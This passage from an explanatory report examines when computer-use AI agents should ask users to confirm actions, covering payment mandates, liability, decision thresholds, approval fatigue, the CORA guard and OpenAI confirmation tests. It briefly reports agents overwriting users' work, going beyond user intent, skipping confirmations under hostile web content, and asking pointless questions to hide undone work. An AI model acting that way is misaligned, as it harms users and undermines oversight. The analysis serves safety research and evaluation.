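This is pre-approval, because the user signs before the final basket exists and so cannot have checked it. The later checks confirm that the basket satisfies the limits, not that the user wants it. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, acknowledges that with agents consent "may be granted in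 advance".

If the user sets a limit of €100 and names the railway, the agent can buy the €98 ticket without asking again, which may be what the user wanted. But it can also buy the Saturday ticket unless the limits specify the Friday train. The protocol's "execution date" limit does not prevent this because it restricts when the agent pays, not when the train leaves.

| What happens | Bank approval under Article 5 | AP2, user present | AP2, limit of €100 signed in advance |
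|---|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to €98 after the user approves | Payment fails | Payment fails | Payment passes |
| The agent chooses Saturday at the same price | Payment passes | Payment passes unless the user notices the date | Payment passes unless the limits identify the train |
| The ticket changes to Saturday after the user approves, at the same price | Payment passes | Payment fails | Payment passes unless the limits identify the train |

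The shop or the provider of the payment method can bring the user back to approve the final basket, for instance when the request did not name a specific product. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the Legal Context Protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, and it records the terms the shop offered and what the agent agreed to. A user who gives an agent $3,000 for a holiday has not chosen the airline, the nonrefundable fare or the travel insurance, and without such a record it may be impossible to show later who did. A check for unfamiliar purchases could still let an ordinary ticket from the user's usual railway through without approval.

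### Adoption by card networks and shops

Google named more than 60 supporting firms when it launched AP2, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google and Mastercard have since contributed AP2 and a related system, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance to become common standards. Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and shops check for themselves what a user authorized. None of this shows how many purchases use the protocols.

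Card networks have also begun to set conditions for agent payments. Visa requires companies that offer them to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that Visa connected its agent payments to ChatGPT in June 2026.

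Some online platforms have restricted AI agents, while others have adjusted their fraud and refund practices to admit them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. Survey results in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) show that half of Americans have made a retail purchase with some help from AI, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent shop and pay.

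### Payments that need no fresh approval

Many payments never reach the user's phone. If a shop has saved the user's card and the bank asks for nothing more, one click by the agent completes the purchase. EU rules allow this in several situations:

- **Trusted payees.** The user can put a shop on a list at the bank, and later payments to it need no authentication. Adding a shop does need authentication, so an agent cannot extend the list alone.
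- **Recurring payments.** Only the first in a series of equal payments to the same payee needs authentication.
- **Small payments.** A bank can let online payments of up to €30 through until a running total or count triggers a check. An agent that bought the wrong €25 item four times might cause no request at all.
- **Low-risk payments.** A provider with a low enough fraud rate can skip authentication if the amount is below a threshold and nothing looks abnormal, such as the spending pattern or the device.

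The bank could classify the €89 ticket as low-risk. It checks for fraud rather than booking mistakes such as a wrong date, so a purchase the agent makes from a familiar railway on the user's own computer may look normal. The bank would then not ask the user to approve the payment, whether the fare was €89 or €98.

These exemptions appeal to companies that want agents to shop without interruptions. Solicitors Journal suggests trusted payees as one route to compliance, and authentication at the start with stored credentials for later payments as another. Both routes turn external validation back into pre-approval. Outside the EU, strong authentication may not be required at all. US law, for example, has no general requirement for it in online payments.

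### Sending, deleting and other actions

Most other critical actions don't pass through a separate institution, like a bank, that holds them until the user agrees. When an agent clicks "Send" on an email, deletes a folder or makes a private document public, the action takes effect without that check.

Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, applies the precedent of payments to an agent that is about to send a confidential file. The sending service could add an approval screen, which should take the file, the recipient and the access rights from the same data that the service will enforce. The agent may explain its recommendation, but it should not be able to change the recipient after approval without triggering a new decision.

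Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, adds a time limit to approvals. In his example, an employee approves an order for machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The system should then cancel the approval and ask again. Tsipursky also reports that Oracle plans to let companies require employees to verify their identity biometrically before sensitive agent operations. This would bring part of the idea to business software but would not cover a private person's mailbox.

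Payments are also unusually easy to summarize, since an amount and a payee convey much of what matters. An agent's request to delete 400 files can't be described as briefly. Adding approval screens everywhere could also cause approval fatigue. Gervais notes that NIST, the US standards agency, no longer accepts login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing the codes.

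### Who bears the loss

The agent cannot be legally responsible under US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, so the loss has to fall on the user, the shop, the bank or the company behind the agent.

Between a US customer and the bank, Mondaq considers the position largely settled. Someone who hands their credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless the bank knew that the customer had withdrawn permission or broke its own security procedures. The details depend on the type of payment:

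| Payment in the US | Usual position when an agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The law presumes that the consumer authorized it if they gave the agent their credentials |
| Consumer credit card | The agent's apparent authority may be enough, but the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed; in practice the shop then bears the loss |
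| Commercial payment order or wire transfer | The customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

A claim that the goods did not arrive as agreed would be weak for the Saturday ticket, since the railway delivered what the agent ordered. Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to Inteligencia's blog post *AI Agent Liability* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the retailer Target also treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

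It is much less clear whether the user can recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Mondaq describes this as the main unresolved risk, because following a card network's rules does not protect the company from a claim that its agent exceeded its authority. The outcome will probably depend on the contract and on what each side can prove.

Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance in Britain on who is liable for payments made by AI agents. In September 2026, six large banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, described the allocation of liability as "unclear and inefficient". The EU is replacing its payment rules, but Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, do not expect compliance to become mandatory until the first half of 2028. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the new rules include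 a refund right for consumers deceived by fraudsters posing as their payment provider. This right would not cover an agent's mistake, such as booking the wrong train.

Better records will sometimes count against the user. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Signed mandates could provide the missing evidence of authorization. If an agent pays €300 against a limit of €100, the mandate is strong evidence for the user. But if it buys the Saturday ticket for €89 after the user has signed a checkout that includes the date, the signed checkout is evidence that the user approved the mistake.

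## When theory says an agent should ask

Decision theory settles whether an agent should ask by comparing the expected cost of asking with the expected cost of acting alone.

### The basic rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes through
- *q*, the user's catch rate (the *c* of the earlier formula)
- *c*, which from here on means the cost of interrupting the user

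If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user bears the cost *c* and rejects a share *q* of wrong actions, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that asking prevents on average. Suppose an interruption costs $0.50, which is a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour, and users catch 80% of wrong actions. For a $60 pair of shoes that the shop won't take back, the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.50 / (0.8 × 60), or about 1%. For a $5,000 transfer the threshold is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. An agent that is 99.5% sure of both actions should buy the shoes and ask about the transfer.

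The catch rate matters as much as the loss. If users catch only 20% of mistakes, the threshold for the shoes rises to about 4%. If they approve everything, asking is never worthwhile, because it takes time without preventing any mistakes.

The rule assumes that users never reject a correct action. If they reject a share *f* of correct actions, and each such rejection costs *R*, the right side becomes *c* + (1 − *p*)*fR*. With *f* at 2% and *R* at $10, the threshold for the shoes rises from about 1% to about 1.5%.

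### Where the rule comes from

The idea goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated *p*(*G*|*E*), the probability that the user had the goal *G* (scheduling something) given the evidence *E* (the text of the message). The expected utility of acting is then

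*p*(*G*|*E*) × *u*(*A*,*G*) + [1 − *p*(*G*|*E*)] × *u*(*A*,¬*G*)

where *u*(*A*,*G*) is the value of acting when the user wants the service and *u*(*A*,¬*G*) is the value of acting when the user does not. Doing nothing and asking the user have equations of the same form. Plotted against *p*(*G*|*E*), the three options are straight lines, and the best choice is whichever line is highest. In the typical case this gives two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

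The rule above follows from the upper threshold. Suppose a correct action is worth 0 and a wrong one −*L*. Asking is worth −*c* if the action is correct and −*c* − (1 − *q*)*L* if it is wrong. Asking and acting have equal expected value when *p*(*G*|*E*) = 1 − *c*/(*qL*), so the agent should ask when the chance of being wrong exceeds *c*/(*qL*).

Horvitz does not include a separate catch rate, presumably because LookOut asked people what they wanted, which they usually know. Approving an agent's action is harder because it requires checking the agent's work. The lower threshold also has a counterpart in computer control. If an action is probably wrong, the agent should look for a better one before asking the user.

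How much an interruption bothers the user also varies. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through a version in which the human can mislead the robot. The robot has dropped an object and must choose a repair. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. They are equal at about 59% accuracy. If the penalty for a question is 10 units,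 the robot should never ask, however poor its diagnosis.

Expected values can be a poor guide to very large losses. A 1 in 8,000 chance of losing $5,000 has an expected cost of 62.5 cents, but someone who could not pay the rent after such a loss would reasonably want more protection than that figure would justify. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents based on language models and adds two kinds of limit. The chance of a loss above a chosen severity must stay below a cap, and interruptions, questions and loss of privacy each have a budget. An agent that does not know whether it is authorized may ask for authorization but may not act.

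Whatever the exact formula, the threshold has to vary with the stakes. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for an agent that needs only as much confidence to click "Confirm Delete" as to click "Next". In the example above, a single threshold of 1% would suit the shoes but would be about 80 times too high for the transfer.

### What happens when critical actions are rare

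Because most of an agent's steps are harmless, even a good detector of critical steps is frustrating to use. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are critical. It returns control on 92% of the critical steps, the rate found in a test of a real agent described in the next section, and needlessly on 5% of the others. The user then gets about 18 necessary requests and 49 needless ones.

| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask | Total |
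|---|---|---|---|
| Critical steps | 18.4 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Other steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All steps | 67.4 | 932.6 | 1,000 |

Over 1,000 steps, 20 of them critical, the agent misses 8% of the critical actions, or 1.6 on average, and about 27% of its requests concern critical ones. That share is low because the agent asks needlessly on 5% of ordinary steps, and there are 49 times as many ordinary steps as critical ones. Cutting needless requests to 1% of ordinary steps would raise the share to 65%.

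The 27% understates the user's problem, because most critical actions are correct and should be approved. If one of the 20 is wrong, the agent makes about 67 requests and the user should reject at most one. A user who approved every request without reading it would be right more than 98% of the time, so experience would give them little reason to start reading.

The chance of a miss also grows with the number of critical actions in a task. At 92% recall, a task with five critical actions has a 34% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.92⁵), if misses are independent.

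Misses may well not be independent. An agent that fails to recognize a shop's unusual "Complete" button as a payment will probably fail every time it sees that button, and a malicious page could suppress several requests in a row. In the extreme case, the agent catches either all five critical actions in a task or none of them. Only 8% of tasks then contain a miss, but in those tasks the user has no protection. The average is 0.4 misses per task whether or not the misses are independent. A user who keeps returning to a website the agent understands badly would be much worse off than average.

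A second checker also adds less when it tends to miss the same actions as the first. If two models each miss 8% of critical actions and their misses are independent, only 0.64% of critical actions get past both. Two language models that read the same misleading screenshot probably share many of their misses, so the true figure could be much closer to 8%.

### How extra requests can reduce protection

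If recall is 92% and the catch rate is 80%, the user's protection from wrong critical actions, *r* × *q*, is 73.6%. A more cautious agent might raise recall to 98% by asking more often. But if the extra requests make users less careful and the catch rate falls to 70%, protection drops to 68.6%. Asking more often helps here only if the catch rate stays above about 75%. In general, protection falls whenever the catch rate drops by a larger proportion than recall rises.

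Research on industrial automation gives reasons to expect such a drop. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined process plants and aircraft in which machines did the routine work and people had to step in when something went wrong. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail, and operators do not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

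A computer control agent's request is an alarm of this kind, and nobody is watching for the request that never comes.

Adding alarms can create new problems. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses operators, and false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones, which human-factors researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Forcing people to engage does not guarantee attention either. Some plants made operators write a log of instrument readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

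The person taking over may also lack context. Bainbridge reported that plant operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has to make decisions with minimal information. A user who gets a request after the agent has clicked forty times is in a similar position, though usually a less urgent one, because a checkout page can normally be left open.

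Three decades later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persisted, in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* The analogy with computer agents is limited because Bainbridge's operators were trained staff who controlled continuous physical processes, while most people who use an agent have no training in supervising one.

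More recently, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. This suggests that they scrutinized the code less, but some of the decline may be reasonable if they had learned that the code was good. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human, which is roughly the basic rule.

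*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how fatigue affects a person reviewing coding agents' actions, such as deploying software or deleting files. A model scored the risk of 125 actions from 0 to 100, and the system asked the simulated reviewer about every action above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until they had received a fixed number of requests. After that, their reliability fell by two percentage points per request until it reached 20%.

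| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. About two thirds of the actions in the test set were also dangerous, whereas an ordinary user's agent would meet very few dangerous actions. The simulation shows that the effect is possible and could be large, but it doesn't show how many requests it takes for the effect to begin.

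If requests do wear people out, the cost *c* in the basic rule should include the harm to later decisions, which grows with the stakes of those decisions. Suppose one needless request lowers the catch rate by 0.1 percentage points for the next 20 requests about critical actions, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The hidden cost of the needless request is then 6 cents if each mistake would cost $60, but $5, ten times the visible cost of the interruption, if each would cost $5,000.

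A request can also delay other requests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who supervises several agents and is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person or do other work. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, since the person can answer while it works. No rule that scores each agent separately gives the best order for answering the questions. The paper's policy compares tasks in pairs, and in 864 simulated cases its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for waiting but not for fatigue or careless approval.

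### CORA: a threshold with a statistical guarantee

The basic rule needs a probability, and the scores that models produce are often unreliable as probabilities. CORA, a system for phone agents published in April 2026, avoids this problem by choosing the threshold from data. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, who are a different team from the Feng and colleagues behind the five levels of autonomy, add it to an existing agent without changing the agent itself. It works as follows:

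1. CORA fixes the user's goal at the start and treats all text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. This is the "Goal-Lock".
2. The agent proposes an action, such as a tap at a certain position.
3. A model called the Guardian reads the goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the action goes ahead.
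5. If the score is higher, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides what to do instead.

The Guardian scores the specific action and not just the screen, because the same screen can show both "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer". Feng, Du and colleagues trained it on 1,588 labelled steps and weighted harmful steps three times as heavily as safe ones.

#### Setting the threshold

The user or developer chooses a risk budget α, such as 1%. CORA then takes *n* labelled steps that played no part in training and finds the highest threshold τ for which

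(harmful steps with a score of τ or less + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration steps and a budget of 1%, at most nine harmful steps may fall at or below the threshold. The method, called conformal risk control, works even if the scores are badly scaled, though a poor Guardian leads to a low threshold and CORA then holds back more actions.

The extra 1 in the formula is the loss of the next, unseen step in the worst case, where the step is harmful and goes ahead. If that step is exchangeable with the calibration steps, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 steps is equally likely, its expected loss equals the average loss over all of them, which the formula keeps at or below α.

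The guarantee is that, on average, at most a share α of all proposed steps are both harmful and executed automatically. Feng, Du and colleagues also describe it as a limit on the share of *automatically executed* steps that are harmful, but that stronger claim does not follow. If CORA executes half of the proposed steps, and 1% of all proposed steps are both harmful and executed, then 2% of the executed steps are harmful.

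The guarantee is also weak when harm is rare. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that executes everything already meets a budget of 1%. A budget has an effect only if it is below the rate of harm when the agent executes everything, and small budgets require a lot of calibration data. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration steps even if the Guardian makes no mistakes, and a budget of 0.0125%, the threshold for the $5,000 transfer, requires at least 7,999. Every harmful step counts equally against the budget, whether it is a mistaken transfer or a minor privacy slip.

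Exchangeability is a demanding assumption. It fails if users install new apps, websites change their layout or the agent gets an update. Steps within one task also depend on each other. Feng, Du and colleagues keep whole tasks together when they divide the data, and they can give more weight to calibration steps from the apps people actually use. They do not claim these measures fully restore the guarantee.

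#### What happens to rejected actions

The Diagnostician writes a short explanation, names a type of harm, and then either aborts the task, asks the user to confirm the action, or tells the agent to reflect and try something else. Only asking for confirmation returns control to the user, which means many of the Guardian's rejections need not interrupt them.

The scoring key for these choices is debatable. The correct response is "abort" for a harmful request from the user, "confirm" for malicious text on the screen, and "reflect" for the agent's own mistakes. In one example of an agent's mistake, the agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button, and CORA asks the user to confirm. Conditional automation requires that response, but it would apparently be wrong under the key.

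#### Test results

In a test of the calibration method with a budget of 5%, CORA set the threshold at 0.952. It executed 90% of 1,075 held-out steps automatically, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed, well within the budget. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would have executed 86% of steps, with a harm rate of 0.56%. The calibrated threshold gave four percentage points more autonomy but about four times as much harm, because the method uses the highest threshold that the budget allows.

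The Goal-Lock made a large difference. At a threshold of 0.7, harmful executed steps fell from 5.58% without it to 1.30% with it.

Another test compared the Diagnostician with a set of simple rules. At the calibrated threshold, harmful executed steps reached 5.67% with the Diagnostician and 8.84% with the rules, both over the 5% budget. More steps went ahead than in the calibration test, so the Diagnostician may have let some rejected actions through. The guarantee covers the Guardian's decision but not what happens afterwards.

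Feng, Du and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 tasks that involve a harmful step and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, 4.37% of steps were both harmful and executed when the agent AutoGLM ran with CORA, compared with 3.58% when it ran without it. CORA did better on "Goal Achievement Rate", scoring 80% to AutoGLM's 44%, but this measure is the share of steps executed, not the share of goals achieved.

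These comparisons deserve little weight. An agent with no guard should execute nearly every step it proposes, so AutoGLM's 44% is hard to interpret. For GPT-5, the reported rate of harm among executed steps (0.34%) is lower than the rate among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

How often CORA intervened needlessly depended heavily on the test. It sent only 0.42% of steps in the harmless tasks to the Diagnostician. On MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, it detected 76% of unsafe cases, compared with 44% for AutoGLM alone, but also flagged 54% of safe ones. It completed eight of 20 ordinary phone tasks, two more than AutoGLM, which is too small a difference to show that the checks help with everyday work. The average step took only slightly longer, 21.4 seconds instead of 20.5.

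CORA is a more principled way to set a threshold than relying on a model's stated confidence, but it concerns only recall. The tests involved no users, so they did not measure how many wrong actions people would reject when CORA prompted them to confirm.

### What the theory leaves out

Both *p* and *L* are poorly known in practice. Pathak and Krishna gave six open models the robot's choice between acting and asking, and told them the costs. A fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often the models asked, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Some of their apparent caution came from the layout of the prompt. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list cut how often it was chosen from 78–100% to 0–6%. These were fairly small models diagnosing failures from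 camera images, so larger ones may do better on a checkout page. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy rather than the model's confidence.

To be 95% confident that an agent errs in fewer than 1 in 8,000 transfers, a developer would need about 24,000 test transfers without an error. Few developers will have such a test, and a new version of the agent would need another. This is a good argument for fixed rules such as OpenAI's requirement to confirm every financial transaction, because when the loss is large enough, no realistic estimate of *p* is low enough to justify skipping the request.

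The loss can be just as uncertain. The price of the shoes is on the page, but the harm from an email sent to the wrong person depends on who that person is and what they do with it. People also judge risk differently. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes, the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Real people may differ more or less than this, but a single value of *L* will not suit every user.

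Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's approach also covers only single decisions, whereas an early mistake by an agent can spoil every later step. Their model schedules checks to minimize the total time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. In an example with five steps, the agent is right 70% of the time on each of the first two steps and 85–90% of the time on the rest. Once the first step has passed a check, the best schedule is to check after the second, third and final steps. In a study with 48 people, a schedule from this model cut completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

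That model assumes that users can recognize an error when they check and that an error only wastes time. It does not cover actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, or harm that arises only from a combination of steps. Suppose an agent shares a folder with an outside contractor, as the user asked, and an hour later tidies the desktop by moving a salary spreadsheet into that folder. Sharing the folder was correct, and moving a file between the user's own folders looks trivial, so an agent that estimates *p* and *L* one step at a time could take both steps without asking. CORA's labels have the same gap, because annotators judged each step without seeing what came later. Asking the user about each step might not help either. One of the experiments discussed below tests whether users notice harmful sequences.

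## Tests of whether agents ask when they should

To measure recall, a tester marks the critical actions in a set of tasks, runs the agent and counts how often it stops at them. The tester also needs steps where the agent should carry on, in order to measure needless requests. Many tests have no such steps, so an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score.

OpenAI has published results of this kind for a series of models, from Operator in January 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It wrote most of the tests, decided which actions were critical and graded its own models. This makes the results more useful for comparing OpenAI models with each other than for predicting how often an agent will stop in a user's browser.

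### UFO's safeguard rate

Microsoft researchers published an earlier test in 2024. Zhang and colleagues gave UFO, the predecessor of UFO², 50 requests: five for each of nine Windows applications, such as Outlook and PowerPoint, and five that involved several applications. Their list of sensitive actions, which they called incomplete, had six entries:

- sending a message or email
- deleting or modifying files and folders
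- closing a window or application
- using the webcam or microphone
- installing or uninstalling software
- retrieving the browser history or stored passwords

UFO asked the user to confirm in 85.7% of requests that involved a sensitive action, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5. This measure, called the "safeguard rate", is the same as recall.

These percentages rest on very few cases. All three are consistent with a set of about 14 sensitive requests, in which UFO asked the user for confirmation on about 12, GPT-4 on about eight and GPT-3.5 on about seven. For 12 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval for UFO's recall is roughly 60% to 96%, which is too wide to support Zhang and colleagues' statement that the rate "proves" UFO can classify sensitive requests accurately.

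UFO's two misses were clearing a recording from a PowerPoint slide and sending a smiley in the chat program WeChat. Both count equally in the safeguard rate, although the smiley hardly matters and the recording might be the only copy.

The researchers also ran each request three times and kept the run with the highest share of correct steps, whereas a user gets only one run. Since they selected runs for correct steps and not for asking, it isn't clear how much this raised the safeguard rate, if at all. But it hides any variation between runs, so an agent that asks before deleting a file in one run and doesn't in another could look perfectly reliable.

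The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker still. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could not operate the computer, so they wrote step-by-step instructions and a person carried them out. A model has less reason to ask permission when a person will carry out each step.

The list of sensitive requests is debatable too. None of the five requests for the programming tool Visual Studio Code counted as sensitive, although one was to download an extension, which is close to installing software.

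### Operator's 92%

OpenAI tested Operator on a much larger set of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

Average recall over 20 categories can be high even if recall in one of them is low. If recall were 96% in 19 categories and 16% in the last, the average would still be 92%. OpenAI did not publish the results for each category, so a user who wanted Operator only for a task such as managing a calendar could not tell whether 92% applied to that task.

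The test also covers only actions that OpenAI's policy already treated as risky. The five serious mistakes in the earlier run of 100 everyday tasks included two bulk removals of email labels and a food delivery order for the wrong item. Ordering food is a purchase, so the agent should obviously ask first. The need to ask is less obvious for removing labels, because it deletes no messages. An agent could fully follow a policy about deletions and still undo the way someone had organized their email.

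OpenAI wrote that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90%. This is hard to reconcile with 92% recall unless users catch almost every mistake when asked to confirm. Under the formula above, 0.92 × *q* = 0.90, so the catch rate *q* would have to be about 98%. The table shows what would happen to the five serious mistakes per 100 tasks at lower catch rates.

| Catch rate | Share of mistakes stopped at 92% recall | Serious mistakes left per 100 tasks |
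|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 37% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 18% | 4.1 |

OpenAI describes no experiment in which people reviewed Operator's requests. It most likely counted a mistake as prevented whenever the agent had asked about it, which would make the 90% figure another estimate of recall. Refusals and watch mode may also have contributed, but OpenAI attributes the reduction mainly to confirmations.

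### Confirmation scores since GPT-5.2

In March 2026 OpenAI changed how it trained models to ask for confirmation and how it tested them. It had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the new model instead learned to follow a policy supplied as text, alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. OpenAI can now correct the policy without retraining the model, and developers can adapt it to their products. The same method would let individual users set stricter rules, though OpenAI did not offer that at launch.

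OpenAI then ran a revised confirmation test on the new model and two older ones. It repeated the test for the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026 and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
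| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

OpenAI does not define these scores. They are presumably recall, as in the Operator test, but they come from a different test, so a rise from 0.92 to 0.94 would not mean that agents had improved.

The scores for payments and important messages are close to perfect, but OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, so it is unclear how reliable a score of 1.00 is. An agent that asked in 100 out of 100 tasks could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. Without the number of tasks, readers also cannot tell whether the drop from 1.00 for GPT-5.5 to 0.98 for GPT-5.6 Sol is a real decline.

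The general score stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 for all seven models, although the later models were considerably more capable. If the remaining misses came from misread screens or poor planning, they should have become rarer. Many may be borderline cases in which the model and the person who labelled the task disagree about whether a request is necessary.

OpenAI gives the model the confirmation policy, so the test probably measures how well the model follows a written list more than how well it recognises danger. This is useful because users get the same list, but if a harmful action is missing from the list, the test cannot count a failure to ask about it as a miss. Hostile content on a web page can also lead an agent to skip a confirmation request, and nothing suggests that these tests included such pages.

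### Overwriting the user's work

An agent can easily overlook that saving a file may destroy work the user did in the meantime. OpenAI tests for this separately. It inserts a simulated user's changes into the agent's working files and measures whether the agent finishes the task without overwriting them.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex in the same test. OpenAI reported 0.90 for GPT-5.5 in April but 0.88 by July. It explains that comparison values come from recent versions of each model and can vary slightly. A difference of 0.02 between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better at avoiding destructive actions.

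GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell further, to 0.83, and the smaller models Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them while working more autonomously, so the lower score may be one effect of that autonomy. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the absolute rates were low.

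The tasks were deliberately hard. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete the task correctly without overwriting anything.

A related test measures whether an agent can undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's alone. GPT-5.5 undid its changes perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for GPT-5.4, and preserved the user's work in 57%, up from 53%.

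These tests concern files in a shared workspace rather than buttons on a screen, and the scores do not measure whether the agent asked before overwriting something. But the tests show why an agent with a high confirmation score can still lose data. It has no reason to stop before overwriting a file if it doesn't know that the file contains the user's new paragraphs.

### Needless requests

OpenAI also checks for unnecessary confirmations in ChatGPT conversations. For the GPT-5.4 card, it took anonymized conversations, had the new model write a new final reply for each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often various unwanted behaviors occurred, including "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". OpenAI groups this with deceptive behaviors, presumably because a model can ask a pointless question instead of admitting that it has not done the work.

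Most ChatGPT conversations involve no computer control, so a rate from this test cannot be combined with the 0.94 for general confirmations. The two together would show how many of an agent's requests deserve attention. Scoring both errors on the same benchmark can also change how a system is judged, as it did for CORA.

OpenAI came closer to a two-sided test with Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands in its coding agent, Codex. It resembles ActionGuard's judge, except that it blocks a command and tells the agent why, where ActionGuard asks the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measurements:

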